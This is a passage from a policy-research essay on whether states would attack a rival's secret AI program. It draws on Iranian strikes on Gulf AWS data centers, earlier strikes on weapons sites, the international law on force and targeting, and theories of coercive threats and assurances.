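The long-term damage was more serious. AWS announced in September that it could not recover data stored only in Bahrain or only in one of its three Emirati zones, according to Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* (2026). AWS divides each of its regions into at least three separate zones so that customers' services can keep running if one fails, but in Bahrain, disruption to a second zone in April took the whole region offline.

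Most customers lost little because they had time to move. AWS began advising those in Bahrain to do so after the first zone was damaged in March, and most had moved before the April disruption, according to Reuters' *Amazon's AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers*. An AI developer with a month's warning could likewise move its model files abroad, but not its chips.

Iran's Fars News Agency said Iran had targeted the Bahrain site to find out how such centers supported its enemy's military and intelligence work. The US military runs some of its computing on AWS, reportedly including an AI model for intelligence analysis, but it is not publicly known whether the strikes affected that work. Iran gave other reasons for later attacks. The Revolutionary Guard described one on Bahrain as retaliation for assassinations, according to Ynet News' *Iran claims strike on Amazon data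 center in Bahrain, threatens more attacks*. In July it said it had carried out another in response to US strikes on an unfinished nuclear power plant, according to w.media's *Iran targets Amazon Web Services data center in Bahrain* (2026). w.media found no confirmation from AWS.

None of these explanations mentions stopping the United States from developing more powerful AI. Iran was retaliating in a war that had already begun. Neither its targets nor the data centers hit in Iran and Russia were secret.

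Iran also threatened a site built specifically for AI. In April it released a video showing the location of Stargate UAE, a $30 billion computing complex that OpenAI and its partners are building in Abu Dhabi. Small Wars Journal reports that Iran threatened to strike the complex if the United States carried out President Donald Trump's threat to bomb Iranian power and desalination plants. Iran was trying to protect those plants, so halting work on AI would not have satisfied its demand.

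The Emirates are rethinking their plans for a 26-square-kilometer data center campus, whose first phase is Stargate UAE. According to Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, officials will now probably spread the data centers around the country and are considering air defenses and underground construction. The company leading the project said work was progressing as planned. Libya similarly dug into the mountain near Tarhunah after Rabta was exposed.

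### Why did states use force in some cases and not in others?

The table compares the cases on three things that might have held an attacker back: civilian use of the site, weak evidence and a target able to retaliate.

| Case | Civilian use of the site | Evidence at the time | Target's power to retaliate | Force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rabta | Claimed | Strong | Low | Threatened |
| Tarhunah | Claimed | Good on Libya's aims, poor on its progress | Low | Threatened |
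| Al-Shifa | Real | Weak | Low | Used |
| Syria, 2013 | Little | Strong | Moderate, with Russian support | Threatened |
| Syria, 2017–18 | Some, at the research center | Strong on the attacks, weaker on the sites | Moderate, with Russian support | Used |
| Soviet program | Real at many sites | Weak until 1989 | Very high | Neither |
| Gulf data centers | Real | The US military's use of AWS was public | High, but already at war | Used |

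The United States struck al-Shifa on weak evidence but did not strike Rabta despite strong evidence. Recent killings explain the difference better. The United States hit al-Shifa after the embassy bombings and Syria after the gas attacks of 2017 and 2018. It had bombed Libya in 1986 after an attack on a Berlin nightclub that American soldiers used. American officials said the al-Shifa strike was meant to prevent further attacks, but they probably would not have ordered it without the embassy bombings. An AI program might give its rivals no such provocation before it succeeded, so Rabta and Tarhunah are closer precedents. The United States made threats over those two plants and acted against their suppliers, but never bombed them.

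Libya and Syria seem to have taken American threats seriously even though their weapons were not nuclear. Libya apparently staged a fire, and Syria gave up most of its stockpile. The United States had bombed Libya four years before the fire and had warships within range of Syria in 2013, and these facts probably mattered more than the type of weapon. But both governments had other reasons to act. Libya may have wanted to ease the pressure on its suppliers, and Syria depended on Russia, which had proposed the deal. Both also kept part of their programs, so a government can believe a threat and respond by hiding its work better.

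Civilian use made it harder to persuade other countries that a site was dangerous. European governments doubted the American claims about Rabta, and many people never accepted the American claims about al-Shifa. But civilian use did not protect al-Shifa or the Amazon data centers. Iran cited the mixing of military and commercial work at Amazon as a reason to attack. Customers such as banks and hospitals may therefore give an AI data center some protection in peacetime, when an attacker still cares what its allies think, but much less once a war has begun.

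The Soviet Union is the only accused state in the table that could have destroyed its accuser, and the only one that nobody threatened or attacked. That fits the idea that a state's military power protects its program, but the weak evidence before 1989 and the diplomacy afterwards could explain the restraint just as well. In Syria, the risk of killing Russian soldiers influenced which targets the United States chose, but it did not prevent the strikes. A Chinese or American AI program would have protection much closer to the Soviet Union's than to Libya's or Sudan's.

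These cases are also famous largely because someone used or threatened force, which makes force look more common than it was. In the late 1980s, US officials believed that about 20 countries had chemical weapons or were trying to get them. In that period, Libya is the only one they are known to have publicly threatened to bomb over such weapons in peacetime. The United States was the accuser in every case except the Gulf strikes, so these cases are very weak evidence of what China or Russia would do if they suspected a rival.

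## Would attacking another country's AI program be lawful?

Bombing a rival's secret AI program in peacetime would almost certainly be illegal, because a program that has harmed no one is neither an armed attack nor proof that one is coming. Lawyers treat whether a state may use force as a separate question from what it may hit once fighting has begun. Choosing lawful targets therefore does not make an illegal war legal, and a government defending itself can still commit a war crime if it bombs an unlawful target.

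### May a state use force at all?

Article 2(4) of the United Nations Charter forbids the "threat or use of force" against another state. The ban therefore covers threatening to bomb a state to change its behavior, as well as bombing it. In 1996 the International Court of Justice advised that a threat to use force is unlawful if using that force would be unlawful.

The UN Charter allows two exceptions to its ban on force. The Security Council can authorize force, but the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France can each veto its decisions, so it would never authorize an attack on an American or Chinese program. The other exception is Article 51, which preserves the right of self-defense "if an armed attack occurs."

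Some lawyers take those words literally and allow force only after an attack has begun. Others would let a state strike first when an attack is imminent, which is preemption as the term has been used so far. They usually take their test from the dispute over the *Caroline*, an American steamboat that British forces destroyed in 1837 because it was supplying rebels in Canada. The need to act must be "instant, overwhelming, and leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation," and the force must be proportionate to the threat.

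*Operation Epic Fury and the International Law on the Use of Force* (D'Alessandra, 2026) describes two ways lawyers now understand imminence. The first is based on time and requires that the attack be about to happen. Under the second, which is based on opportunity, the attack may be further off, but this must be the last chance to avert it.

A strike on an AI program may come too late once the rival has copied its finished model. But the last chance to stop a rival from gaining an ability is different from the last chance to stop an attack, so this alone may not satisfy the second version. Terry Gill, a professor of military law, writes in the Lieber Institute's *Israel (and the United States) vs. Iran* (2025) that even a broad reading would require persuasive evidence that the rival could launch a serious attack in the foreseeable future and has taken concrete steps toward one. It would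 also require that no other option be available. In the scenario of the unexplained building, the watching state doesn't know what the model will be able to do, has seen no preparations for an attack, and has not yet tried diplomacy.

President George W. Bush's administration proposed a much looser standard in its 2002 National Security Strategy. It argued that governments had to "adapt the concept of imminent threat" to enemies who would not visibly mobilize armies (section *Prevent Our Enemies from Threatening Us*). The United States would act "even if uncertainty remains as to the time and place of the enemy's attack" (quoted in PBS 2002). Brookings (2002) pointed out that this extended preemption to include preventive war.

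A government could easily apply the reasoning of the 2002 strategy to AI. The strategy held that the risk of doing nothing grows with the threat, and few threats sound greater than a rival gaining a decisive strategic advantage. But China could use the same argument to justify bombing an American data center. Gill objects that such a reading of self-defense would make it almost the same as preventive war. Legal scholar Marko Milanovic, quoted in Middle East Eye, says most international lawyers consider preventive self-defense "legally untenable." According to UN News' *High-level panel named by Annan proposes far-reaching changes to bolster UN*, a UN panel took a middle position in 2004. It accepted preemption when an attack is truly imminent and said that the Security Council might have to act earlier against weapons of mass destruction. But a state with a veto could block Council action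 against itself.

The United States did not rely on imminence to justify its 2026 war with Iran. The US State Department's *Operation Epic Fury and International Law* (2026) argues that Iran's earlier attacks had begun an armed conflict that never ended, so the United States did not have to show that a new attack was imminent. D'Alessandra rejects this argument because the two countries were not fighting just before the war. Even if the argument holds for Iran, it would not justify attacking a rival that has attacked nobody.

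Another passage in the memorandum, which could matter more for AI, says that judgments of imminence should consider how destructive nuclear weapons are, how the rival has behaved, and whether there will be later chances to act. It adds that secrecy increases the danger because other states may get no warning. A government worried about superintelligence could make each of these points, but it would still have to show that the AI was comparable to a nuclear weapon and that the rival meant to use it.

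No general treaty forbids a state to build powerful AI or requires it to declare its data centers, so secrecy alone breaks no rule. Iraq, Syria and Iran, by contrast, had all promised not to build nuclear weapons. Lubin's *Technology and the Law of Jus Ante Bellum* (2025) finds glaring gaps in how international law regulates peacetime military preparations with disruptive technology. Article XII of the draft treaty from *If Anyone Builds It* would close this gap by interpreting Article 51 of the UN Charter to permit preemptive action against superintelligence, but a treaty cannot bind states that refuse to join.

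### How did governments respond to past strikes?

Governments almost unanimously condemned Israel's 1981 attack on Iraq's Osirak reactor. The Security Council, including the United States, voted 15 to 0 for *Resolution 487* (1981), which called the attack a "clear violation" of the Charter, said Iraq was entitled to redress, and urged Israel to open its own nuclear facilities to inspection. The practical penalties were small. The United States briefly withheld four F-16 fighters from Israel, then resisted efforts to exclude it from UN bodies.

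Few governments protested when Israel bombed Syria's al-Kibar reactor in 2007. Iran, Russia and North Korea criticized the raid, but the Security Council never took it up. Syria complained about the intrusion into its airspace but claimed there had been no damage. It did not ask for a Council meeting, since a debate would have drawn attention to the reactor it was hiding. A state with a covert AI program might keep quiet for the same reason. Gill warns against treating such silence as legal approval, because governments that say nothing have not accepted a new rule.

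The strikes on Iran in June 2025 divided governments and, to a lesser extent, lawyers. Israel and the United States sent the UN letters claiming anticipatory and collective self-defense, which Opinio Juris' *Jus ad Bellum Under Strain* (2025) considers insufficient. Britain told the Security Council that the United States had acted to "alleviate" a threat but avoided saying whether the action was legal, according to Just Security's *International Reactions to Military Strikes on Iran* (2026). Michael Schmitt, a prominent specialist in the law of war, was open to the view that Israel's campaign was lawful.

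Schmitt did not think the same case could be made in 2026, and neither did most of his colleagues. *Three independent justifications for the U.S./Israeli operations against Iran* (2026) defends the minority view. Yet Canada and Australia supported the new campaign within hours, and Germany's chancellor, Friedrich Merz, said classifying it under international law would have little effect. Belgium's foreign minister admitted the campaign broke the rules but called it justified for global security. Spain and Italy called it illegal, and China and Russia condemned it.

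Yuval Shany and Amichai Cohen, two Israeli law professors, try to explain this gap between lawyers and governments in Just Security's *The International Community at a Crossroads Over Iran* (2026). They suggest many governments saw the war as illegal but legitimate, partly because Iran had killed thousands of protesters in January and threatened its neighbors. They also see signs of an older claim that no law can stop a state from preserving itself, and they consider that claim open to abuse. *Aggression, Plain and Simple* (2026), a reply to them, calls the war a clear act of aggression.

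If Shany and Cohen are right, the tolerance depended on Iran's reputation as much as on its nuclear program. A state known only for building AI in secret would not have lost other governments' sympathy in that way. Resolution 487 is also a poor guide to what would happen if the United States or China attacked, because either could veto any condemnation.

### What may an attacker hit once fighting has begun?

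The law of war applies as soon as one state attacks another, and it binds both sides equally, whoever started the fighting. Its central rule on targets comes from Article 52 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions. A building is a military objective if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action, and if destroying, capturing or disabling it would offer a definite military advantage at the time. A building that doesn't meet both conditions is civilian. The United States, Israel and Iran never joined the protocol, but the same definition binds them as customary law.

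Suppose a data center stores hospital records, runs a bank's payments, and helps an army choose targets. The army's use almost certainly makes the data center a military objective, even though the hospital and the bank also use it, because the law has no intermediate category for "dual-use" buildings.

A data center that is training a powerful model for no known military customer is a harder case. Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers* argues that a site is a lawful target only if the armed forces already use it or are almost certain to use it later, and that having trained a military model in the past is not enough. By that standard, an attacker who waited until the model was finished and running elsewhere could no longer justify bombing the data center that trained it.

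Ronald Alcala and Hitoshi Nasu of the US Military Academy go further in the Lieber Institute's *Dual-Purpose Objects* (2026). They think a data center can qualify as a military objective because of its purpose, before any army uses it. A contract for military use could be enough evidence of that purpose, as could exceptionally powerful computers in some cases. This would expose many AI companies' sites to attack during a war. But they also point out that destroying a machine may bring no definite military advantage if the enemy has plenty of alternatives. Backup copies of a model therefore weaken both the legal case for a strike and its practical value.

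An attacker who is unsure what a building does must presume it is civilian. Iran said it hit an Amazon site in Bahrain to find out how such centers supported its enemies. That justification fails because an attacker has to identify a military objective before striking. Opinio Juris' *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* (2026) considers the Gulf strikes likely war crimes. Just Security's analysis is more cautious, since the public does not know whether any army was using the sites.

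Under the rule of proportionality, even a lawful target may not be attacked if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military gain. Governments disagree about which harms to count when civilians and an army share a building. The United States and Israel treat the whole building as the target, while the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) counts damage to its civilian parts.

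| Harm from bombing the shared data center | US and Israeli view | ICRC view |
|---|---|---|
| People killed in or near the building | Counts | Counts |
| Patients who die because hospital systems fail | Counts if foreseeable | Counts if foreseeable |
| Servers that only the bank or hospital uses | Does not count | Counts |
| Loss of civilian data | Does not count | Disputed |
| Customers temporarily unable to reach their money | Does not count | Does not count |

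Cloud companies seldom reveal which customers use which building, so an attacker might not foresee deaths in a distant hospital and would then leave them out when weighing the expected civilian harm. The attacker must also take feasible precautions, which in the ICRC's view could mean disabling the army's servers with a cyberattack instead of bombing the whole building. The defending state also has a duty to keep military computing separate from hospital systems where it can.

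Nuclear power stations, which AI developers want as a source of electricity, have stronger protection. Article 56 of the same protocol forbids attacks on them, even when they are military objectives, if an attack could release radiation and cause severe civilian losses. The rule also covers nearby military objectives, so a data center beside a reactor might be protected. A station can lose this protection if it gives regular, significant and direct support to military operations and an attack is the only feasible way to end that support. An attacker that could cut the power lines instead would struggle to meet the second condition. Article 56 does not cover enrichment plants or research reactors such as Osirak. China and Russia are parties to the protocol, but the United States does not accept this article as binding.

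### When does a cyberattack count as force?

No treaty defines when a cyber operation becomes a use of force. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), written by a group of international lawyers, gives the most widely cited answer. It treats a cyber operation as a use of force if its scale and effects match those of a physical operation that would count as one. Most lawyers think Stuxnet qualified when it wrecked Iranian centrifuges, and malware that burned out thousands of AI chips probably would too.

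Secretly corrupting a training run so that the model is useless is much less clearly a use of force, because it breaks no machines. Many lawyers would say it isn't one. France said in 2019 that it would not rule out treating an operation without physical effects as a use of force, and the Netherlands said the same about operations that cause very serious economic damage. Both positions might apply to a ruined training run that had cost billions of dollars.

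Lawyers also disagree about what the victim may do in return. Article 51 requires an armed attack before a state may fight back, and the International Court of Justice held in 1986 that only the gravest uses of force qualify. The United States instead claims a right of self-defense against any illegal use of force. The *Tallinn Manual* reports that its experts could not agree on whether Stuxnet was an armed attack.

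An operation that falls short of a use of force can still be illegal. It may amount to coercive interference in another state's affairs, and France, unlike Britain, thinks that merely penetrating a country's networks can violate its sovereignty. The victim could then respond with countermeasures, which are acts that would normally be unlawful, but not with force. A government that wants to avoid giving its rival a legal ground for war therefore has a reason to sabotage the work without damaging the hardware.

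### Does illegality stop attacks?

Illegality discourages attacks but has not reliably prevented them. Fear of condemnation contributed to India's decision not to attack Kahuta and to Bush's decision not to bomb al-Kibar. It did not stop Israel from attacking in 1981, and the lawyers' near consensus did not stop the 2026 war. The State Department published its full legal argument almost two months after that war began.

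Leaders face little risk of being prosecuted personally. No international court has tried anyone for the crime of aggression since the Nuremberg and Tokyo tribunals after the Second World War. The International Criminal Court cannot try nationals of non-member states for it, and the United States, China, Russia and Israel are not members.

The consequences of an unlawful attack come mainly from other governments, which can withhold bases, intelligence, weapons or trade. They are most serious for an attacker that needs those governments' help, and a campaign against a large AI program spread over many sites would probably need a lot of it.

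## What makes a threat of force believable?

Governments often threaten force, although the UN Charter forbids threats as well as the use of force, because a successful threat achieves their aim without a war. To stop a rival's program this way, a government needs both a credible threat and a credible assurance that it won't attack if the rival complies. Governments and scholars have mostly focused on the threat, but many threats seem to fail because the target doubts the assurance.

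### Why is it hard to make a state stop?

Carrying out a threat usually hurts the state that made it, so the target has reason to suspect a bluff. The United States faced this problem after 1945, when it promised to fight for distant allies. The economist Thomas Schelling used game theory to suggest that a state can make its threats more believable by tying its own hands so that it cannot easily back out (Reiter 2025, *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility*). His best-known illustration is the game of chicken, in which two drivers race toward each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window can no longer swerve, so the other driver must swerve to avoid a crash.

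Schelling also explained why compellence is harder than deterrence. A deterrent threat can stay in place for decades, and nothing happens unless the rival acts. A compellent threat needs a deadline, because without one the rival can stall forever. If the deadline is too short, the rival has no time to comply. The rival has to give way visibly, whereas a deterred state can say it never planned to act. A rival that has denied having a program has to admit it lied before it can visibly give the program up.

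The political scientist Todd Sechser collected 210 cases from 1918 to 2001 in which a state demanded a change in another state's behavior and threatened military force. The targets gave way in about 40% of them. *The Art of Coercion* (Pauly 2025) gives lower estimates for American threats, at 18%, 29% or 31% depending on how one counts, and cites 36% for threats by stronger states in general. These rates probably understate how much states fear attack, because they leave out governments that change their behavior before anyone makes a demand.

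Nuclear weapons seem to add little to a threat's chance of success. Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann tested this on the same 210 threats, using a stricter definition of success. Nuclear-armed states succeeded about 20% of the time and other states about 32%. After accounting for other differences between the cases, they found no nuclear advantage. They argue that nuclear weapons are good for punishing an invader but poor for extracting a concession, because using them over a limited dispute would harm the threatener far more than the concession would benefit it.

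Matthew Kroenig, by contrast, studied 20 crises between nuclear-armed states and found that the side with the larger arsenal was more likely to prevail. But some of those states were defending what they already had, so his result is weaker evidence about demands that a rival stop doing something.

### How can a government show that it is not bluffing?

*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) distinguishes two kinds of costly signal. A government *sinks costs* when it takes a step, such as mobilizing troops, that is expensive whether or not the threat works. It *ties its hands* when it does something that will hurt it only if it backs down, such as making a public promise that voters would punish it for breaking.

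Suppose, with invented numbers, that a government puts the value of stopping a rival's program at 3 and the harm from a war at 4. Fighting would leave it worse off by 1, but a successful bluff would gain it 3. If it has to spend more than 3 on moving aircraft into range before the rival takes the threat seriously, even a successful bluff leaves it worse off. A rival that sees the aircraft arrive can therefore infer that stopping the program is worth more to the government than it spent on moving them.

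Now suppose the president instead promises on television to bomb the site and would lose 2 in domestic support by breaking the promise. Fighting, at a loss of 1, is now better than backing down, so the threat is no longer a bluff. The president loses nothing by the promise if the rival gives in. But if the rival fails to notice that the threat has become real, the two states will fight a war that the government originally wanted to avoid.

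The example matches Fearon's result that leaders do better on average by tying their hands than by sinking costs, even though tying their hands makes war more likely. He also finds that leaders in his model never bluff with either signal. He acknowledges that some real leaders do bluff, which he cannot explain with the model. *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises* shows that bluffing becomes possible in a model where moving forces both costs money and improves the chances of winning. Bombers arriving at a nearby base also look the same to the target whether they are a message or the first step of an attack.

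In an experiment on members of Israel's parliament, Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon (2018) found that a state seemed more determined when it sent either of two kinds of costly signal, those that make backing down costly (tying hands) and those that are costly to send in the first place (sinking costs). But the politicians differed considerably in how credible they found the signals, and their general outlook on foreign policy explained these differences better than their military or political experience did. A signal that convinces one leader may therefore fail to convince another.

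#### Do voters punish empty threats?

Political scientists call the domestic political damage a leader suffers for making a threat and then backing down an *audience cost*. Fearon argued in 1994 that democracies should win more crises because their leaders face higher audience costs, which makes their threats easier to believe.

Snyder and Borghard (2011), in *The Cost of Empty Threats*, looked at crises since 1945 and found hardly any sign that leaders make threats believable by risking punishment at home if they back down. Leaders seldom commit themselves to a specific action, because they want to keep their options open. The Eisenhower administration, for instance, promised to answer aggression "at places and with means of our own choosing," which left it free to decide how to respond. Voters also care more about whether a policy is wise than whether it matches an earlier speech. Snyder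 and Borghard found no case in which a public that opposed using force punished its leader for failing to carry out a threat. In the Suez crisis of 1956, which had one of the clearest ultimatums they could find, the British government backed down without being punished for it.

Defenders of the theory reply that leaders who fear punishment avoid making empty threats, so the punishment rarely appears in the historical record. Snyder and Borghard partly agree, but point out that leaders do sometimes abandon their threats, and that historians can see what happened next.

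They also doubt that authoritarian governments understand audience costs well enough for the mechanism to work. Takei, Moon and Imada (2026), in *Audience costs in the eyes of an adversary*, tested a version of this on 1,404 Americans. In their scenario, a foreign country objects to a US military base in a neighboring state. Some participants read that the objecting country's leader threatened to remove the base by force and then did nothing, and others read that the leader made no threat. The share who thought the leader's own people would approve was 28.6 percentage points lower among those who read about the empty threat.

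The fall was about the same whether the country was a democracy (27.1 points) or a dictatorship (30.0). Before participants learned the outcome, the threat had also raised the share expecting an attack by 22 to 24 points in both cases. Ordinary people therefore seem to understand audience costs but not to find democracies' threats more believable because of them. The historical crises are probably a better guide than the survey, which tells participants plainly that the leader backed down, while real leaders can usually find an excuse. A televised ultimatum from Washington may make a threat somewhat more believable, but Beijing would have little reason to treat it as proof that the United States would use force.

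### Does backing down weaken the next threat?

Between 1958 and 1962, the Soviet Union repeatedly made threats and then backed down, but American and British officials took its threats more seriously as its power grew. Press's *What causes credibility?* (2001) found this in American and British archives from three crises over Berlin and Cuba. If reputation mattered most, the officials should have taken each new threat less seriously. Leaders often say they must carry out a threat or nobody will believe them again, and these officials worried constantly about their own countries' reputations, though they did not judge the Soviet Union by its record.

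Press found a similar pattern among German leaders in the 1930s. They believed British and French threats when the military balance favored those countries and dismissed them once it favored Germany. He concludes that leaders judge a threat by the other side's current power and interests, so a country should not fight just to protect its reputation.

*Revisiting Reputation* (Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo, 2015) argues that leaders use an opponent's record to judge how much it cares before a crisis starts, then discuss newer information in their meetings during the crisis, so records of those meetings are the wrong place to look for the effects of reputation. In 1982, Argentina's foreign minister expected Britain not to fight for the Falkland Islands, partly because it had backed away from using force over Suez and Rhodesia. That belief contributed to the decision to invade, but a historian who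 read only the records from after the invasion would find no direct evidence of it.

They therefore studied which countries get challenged in the first place, using data on 2,332 militarized incidents from 1816 to 2001. They counted a country as having backed down if it yielded in a dispute without using force.

| Comparison | Difference in the chance of a new challenge |
|---|---|
| Yielded last year, compared with not in ten years | More than twice as high |
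| The same, counting only challengers from outside the earlier dispute | About 60% higher |
| No military victory in ten years, compared with one last year | 50% higher |
| Yielded over territory last year: chance of a new territorial challenge | More than 15 times as high |

The first result accounts for some countries getting into more disputes than others. A change of leader did not noticeably improve a country's reputation. Yielding over other issues had a much smaller and statistically insignificant effect on later territorial disputes.

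Both sides of this argument may be partly right, because a poor record may invite a challenge while power and interests decide how the crisis ends. Even a doubled risk is usually small, since most pairs of countries have no dispute in a given year. The results also suggest that lessons from one dispute apply best to similar disputes. If so, China could learn little about how the United States would respond to a secret AI program from President Obama's decision not to strike Syria after it crossed his red line. No state has a record of enforcing demands about AI, so a rival would have to judge a threat mostly by power and interests.

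### Why might a state defy a threat it believes?

Pauly (2024), in *Damned If They Do, Damned If They Don't*, argues that even severe and believable threats can fail if the target doubts that complying will spare it. Steps that make a threat more believable often make the promise of restraint less believable, a problem he calls the *assurance dilemma*.

Suppose a program is worth 3 to the state that owns it, and an attack would do that state 10 in damage. (For simplicity, ignore the chance that the attack would also destroy the program.) The owner thinks it has a 60% chance of being attacked if it continues and a 10% chance if it stops. Stopping reduces the expected damage from 6 to 1, a saving of 5, which is more than the program is worth, so the owner stops.

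The threatening government now tries to strengthen its position by sending more bombers and winning over hawkish politicians and allies. These new supporters seem to want a war regardless of what the owner does, so the owner raises its estimate of the chance of attack to 90% if it continues the program and 70% if it stops. Stopping reduces its expected loss by only 2, which is less than the program is worth, so the owner keeps building, and the threat is less effective even though it is more believable.

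Pauly gives several reasons why a target might expect punishment even if it complies. The threatening state may be insincere and use diplomacy as cover, as Japan did in 1941 when it kept negotiating with the United States after deciding on war. It may also use the same punishment to enforce several demands. In the 1980s, South Africa's leaders believed that concessions on nuclear weapons would bring no relief from sanctions, because the sanctions were also meant to end apartheid.

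Even if the state making the threat keeps its word, another state may attack. Iran had to consider Israel, which took no part in negotiating the 2015 nuclear agreement. Pauly notes that Iran entered negotiations only after the most credible Israeli threat had passed, which is hard to explain if threats alone produce concessions.

A confession can also reveal things the other side didn't know and make it angrier. Iraq destroyed its weapons programs after the 1991 Gulf War, but it admitted only what it thought inspectors had already discovered. When nothing Iraq did seemed to satisfy them, Saddam Hussein told his advisers that it could have "sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without inspectors." In 2003, by contrast, Britain and the United States privately showed Libyan officials what they had learned about Libya's secret nuclear purchases, so Libya could admit to the program without revealing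 much that was new.

Assurances get little attention in American strategy documents. Pauly counted the threats and assurances in US National Security Strategies since 1987 and found about 13 times as many threats as assurances.

Pauly's evidence comes from four countries, although states have threatened sanctions or force over nuclear proliferation on at least 21 occasions, and other causes contributed to the outcome in all four. The Iranian agreement, for example, followed changes of leadership in both Iran and the United States and offered Iran substantial benefits. Iran is also a partial counterexample, because it scaled back its weapons work in 2003, when American troops had just invaded Iraq and nobody was offering Iran assurances. A senior US official, asked what Iran should learn from the invasion, replied, "Take a number." Pauly responds that a state will accept a weaker assurance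 when it faces a more severe threat, and that Iran gave up only part of its program and hid the rest.

Israel's attack on Iran in June 2025 has made assurances harder to give. The bombing began on June 13, two days before American and Iranian negotiators were due to meet again. Whatever the United States intended, other governments now have an example of a state that was attacked while it was negotiating.

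### Do nuclear weapons protect their owner from a limited strike?

The states most likely to build very powerful AI have nuclear weapons. In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Fearon argues that even a state with an enormous military lead from AGI could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival. But bombing one building is a much smaller attack than an invasion, and a government might hope that its rival would not start a nuclear war in response.

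The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949. A year later the United States had about 300 bombs and the Soviet Union perhaps five, and some Americans wanted to attack before the gap closed. In August 1950 Navy Secretary Francis Matthews publicly suggested starting a war to compel peace. Days later the air force suspended General Orvil Anderson, who had told a reporter that he could destroy the Soviet atomic sites within a week if ordered to. President Truman said in a radio address that Americans did not believe in preventive war.

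The Soviet Union's protection from attack came mostly from its conventional forces, not its few atomic bombs. This is consistent with Ludvik's finding that the threat of conventional retaliation restrains attackers. A 1949 military study had estimated that atomic attacks on 70 Soviet cities would cut the country's industrial capacity by 30–40% but would not make it surrender. NSC-68, a secret policy paper of April 1950, warned that the Soviet army could still overrun most of Europe and Asia, and that many Americans would find attacking the Soviet Union morally repugnant.

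**The Soviet Union and China, 1969.** In March 1969 Chinese troops ambushed a Soviet patrol on a disputed river island and killed about 30 men. China had tested a hydrogen bomb two years earlier but had few nuclear weapons and no missile that could reach Moscow. The Soviet Union wanted talks on the border, but China refused. In August a Soviet diplomat in Washington asked an American official how the United States would react to a Soviet attack on China's nuclear sites.

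Chinese leaders seem to have become seriously alarmed late that month, after American officials told reporters that the Soviet Union had also sounded out its allies about such an attack. In September the Soviet and Chinese premiers met at Beijing's airport, and border talks opened in October. By then the Chinese leaders feared that the talks were cover for a surprise attack, and many of them left the capital as a result.

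Historians still dispute whether the Soviet Union was bluffing, but its threat helped persuade China to negotiate. The threat did not stop the Chinese nuclear program, and China carried out two nuclear tests in late September, during the crisis. China gave up little by agreeing to talk, and it might well have refused a demand to give up its bombs.

**India and Pakistan, May 2025.** Gunmen killed 26 people in Indian-administered Kashmir in April 2025. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement. On May 7 India struck nine sites that it said militant groups were using, and Pakistan shot down Indian aircraft. By May 10 each country was attacking the other's air bases. One of India's targets, Nur Khan, is near the headquarters that manages Pakistan's nuclear weapons. India denied hitting a hill complex that analysts associate with nuclear storage. The two countries agreed to a ceasefire on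 May 10.

On June 1, 2025, Ukraine used 117 small drones, smuggled into Russia in trucks, to attack bombers at air bases as far away as Siberia. Ukraine claimed to have hit 41 aircraft, while US officials estimated it had hit about 20 and destroyed 10. The bombers could carry nuclear weapons, but Russia had been using them to fire conventional missiles at Ukraine. Russia's published nuclear policy allows a nuclear response to attacks on military sites if losing them would disrupt its ability to retaliate, but Russia responded with conventional missiles and drones.

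| Case | What the attacker struck | What it spared |
|---|---|---|
| United States and Soviet Union, around 1950 | Nothing | Everything |
| Soviet Union and China, 1969 | Chinese troops on the border | Nuclear sites and cities |
| India and Pakistan, May 2025 | Alleged militant sites, then air bases and air defenses | Known nuclear sites, national leaders |
| Ukraine and Russia, June 2025 | Bombers at air bases | Missile silos, submarines, warhead stores |

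Nuclear weapons do not prevent every attack on their owner's territory, but they may have influenced what India chose to hit in Pakistan and what Ukraine chose to hit in Russia. Both attackers left their opponent able to retaliate with nuclear weapons and did not try to overthrow its government, so neither Pakistan nor Russia had to choose between using those weapons and losing them. But neither attacker had much ability to destroy its opponent's whole arsenal, so weakness may explain some of this restraint.

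These recent attacks are also an imperfect guide to a strike on a secret AI program. India was responding to a massacre, and Ukraine was defending itself against the invasion Russia began in 2022. No state is known to have bombed a nuclear-armed rival's weapons program in peacetime. A rival that believed its AI program would determine its future might also respond more forcefully than Russia did to the loss of old bombers.

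A state that threatens retaliation to protect its AI program also has to be believed, which Kreps and colleagues consider difficult when the aim is to deter limited attacks. If China threatened nuclear war over a damaged data center, few governments would believe it. They would be more likely to believe a threat to hit an American data center in return.

### When should the owner of a hidden program believe a threat?

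The program's owner first has to judge whether its rival has found the program. A rival that names the building, describes the equipment inside and knows when the work is due to finish could probably attack the site. Such detail also makes it safer for the owner to comply, as it did for Libya, because complying would reveal little that the rival didn't already know. But the owner also learns which secrets have leaked and gains time to move equipment. A vague threat is therefore hard to interpret, because the rival may be protecting a good source or may only suspect that the program exists.

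The threat should also match what the attacker would gain and lose by carrying it out. A rival with nuclear weapons has more reason to believe a threat of sabotage or a few missiles than one of a long bombing campaign. It may believe the smaller threat and still carry on if it expects the damage to delay its work by only a few months. Against a weaker rival, a larger threat is easier to believe, and past strikes on similar programs make it more believable still.

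A government's actions out of public view can be better evidence of whether it will use force than its speeches. A government that was bluffing would find it expensive or embarrassing to ask allies for the use of their bases, warn them to prepare for retaliation or move its own citizens out of range. China took the Soviet threat more seriously after learning that Moscow had consulted other governments. Such preparations can also mean that the attacker has already decided on war, in which case complying may not prevent an attack.

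*The True Sources of Coercive Leverage*, the last chapter of Pauly's book, argues that the threat of force and the assurance that compliance will prevent an attack must be credible at the same time. With a hidden program, this depends heavily on what the threatening government demands. If it demands that inspectors be let into one building by a certain date, both governments will know whether the rival has complied. But the rival could fully obey a demand to end all secret work on advanced AI and still be unable to prove it, which would give it good reason to expect an attack anyway.

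## How could a secret AI program be found, and how sure could an attacker be?

Researchers have published far more about finding hidden AI sites than about uncovering a program's purpose or progress. A large data center is easy to see from above, but the work its computers do leaves few traces outside the building.

### What gives a program away?

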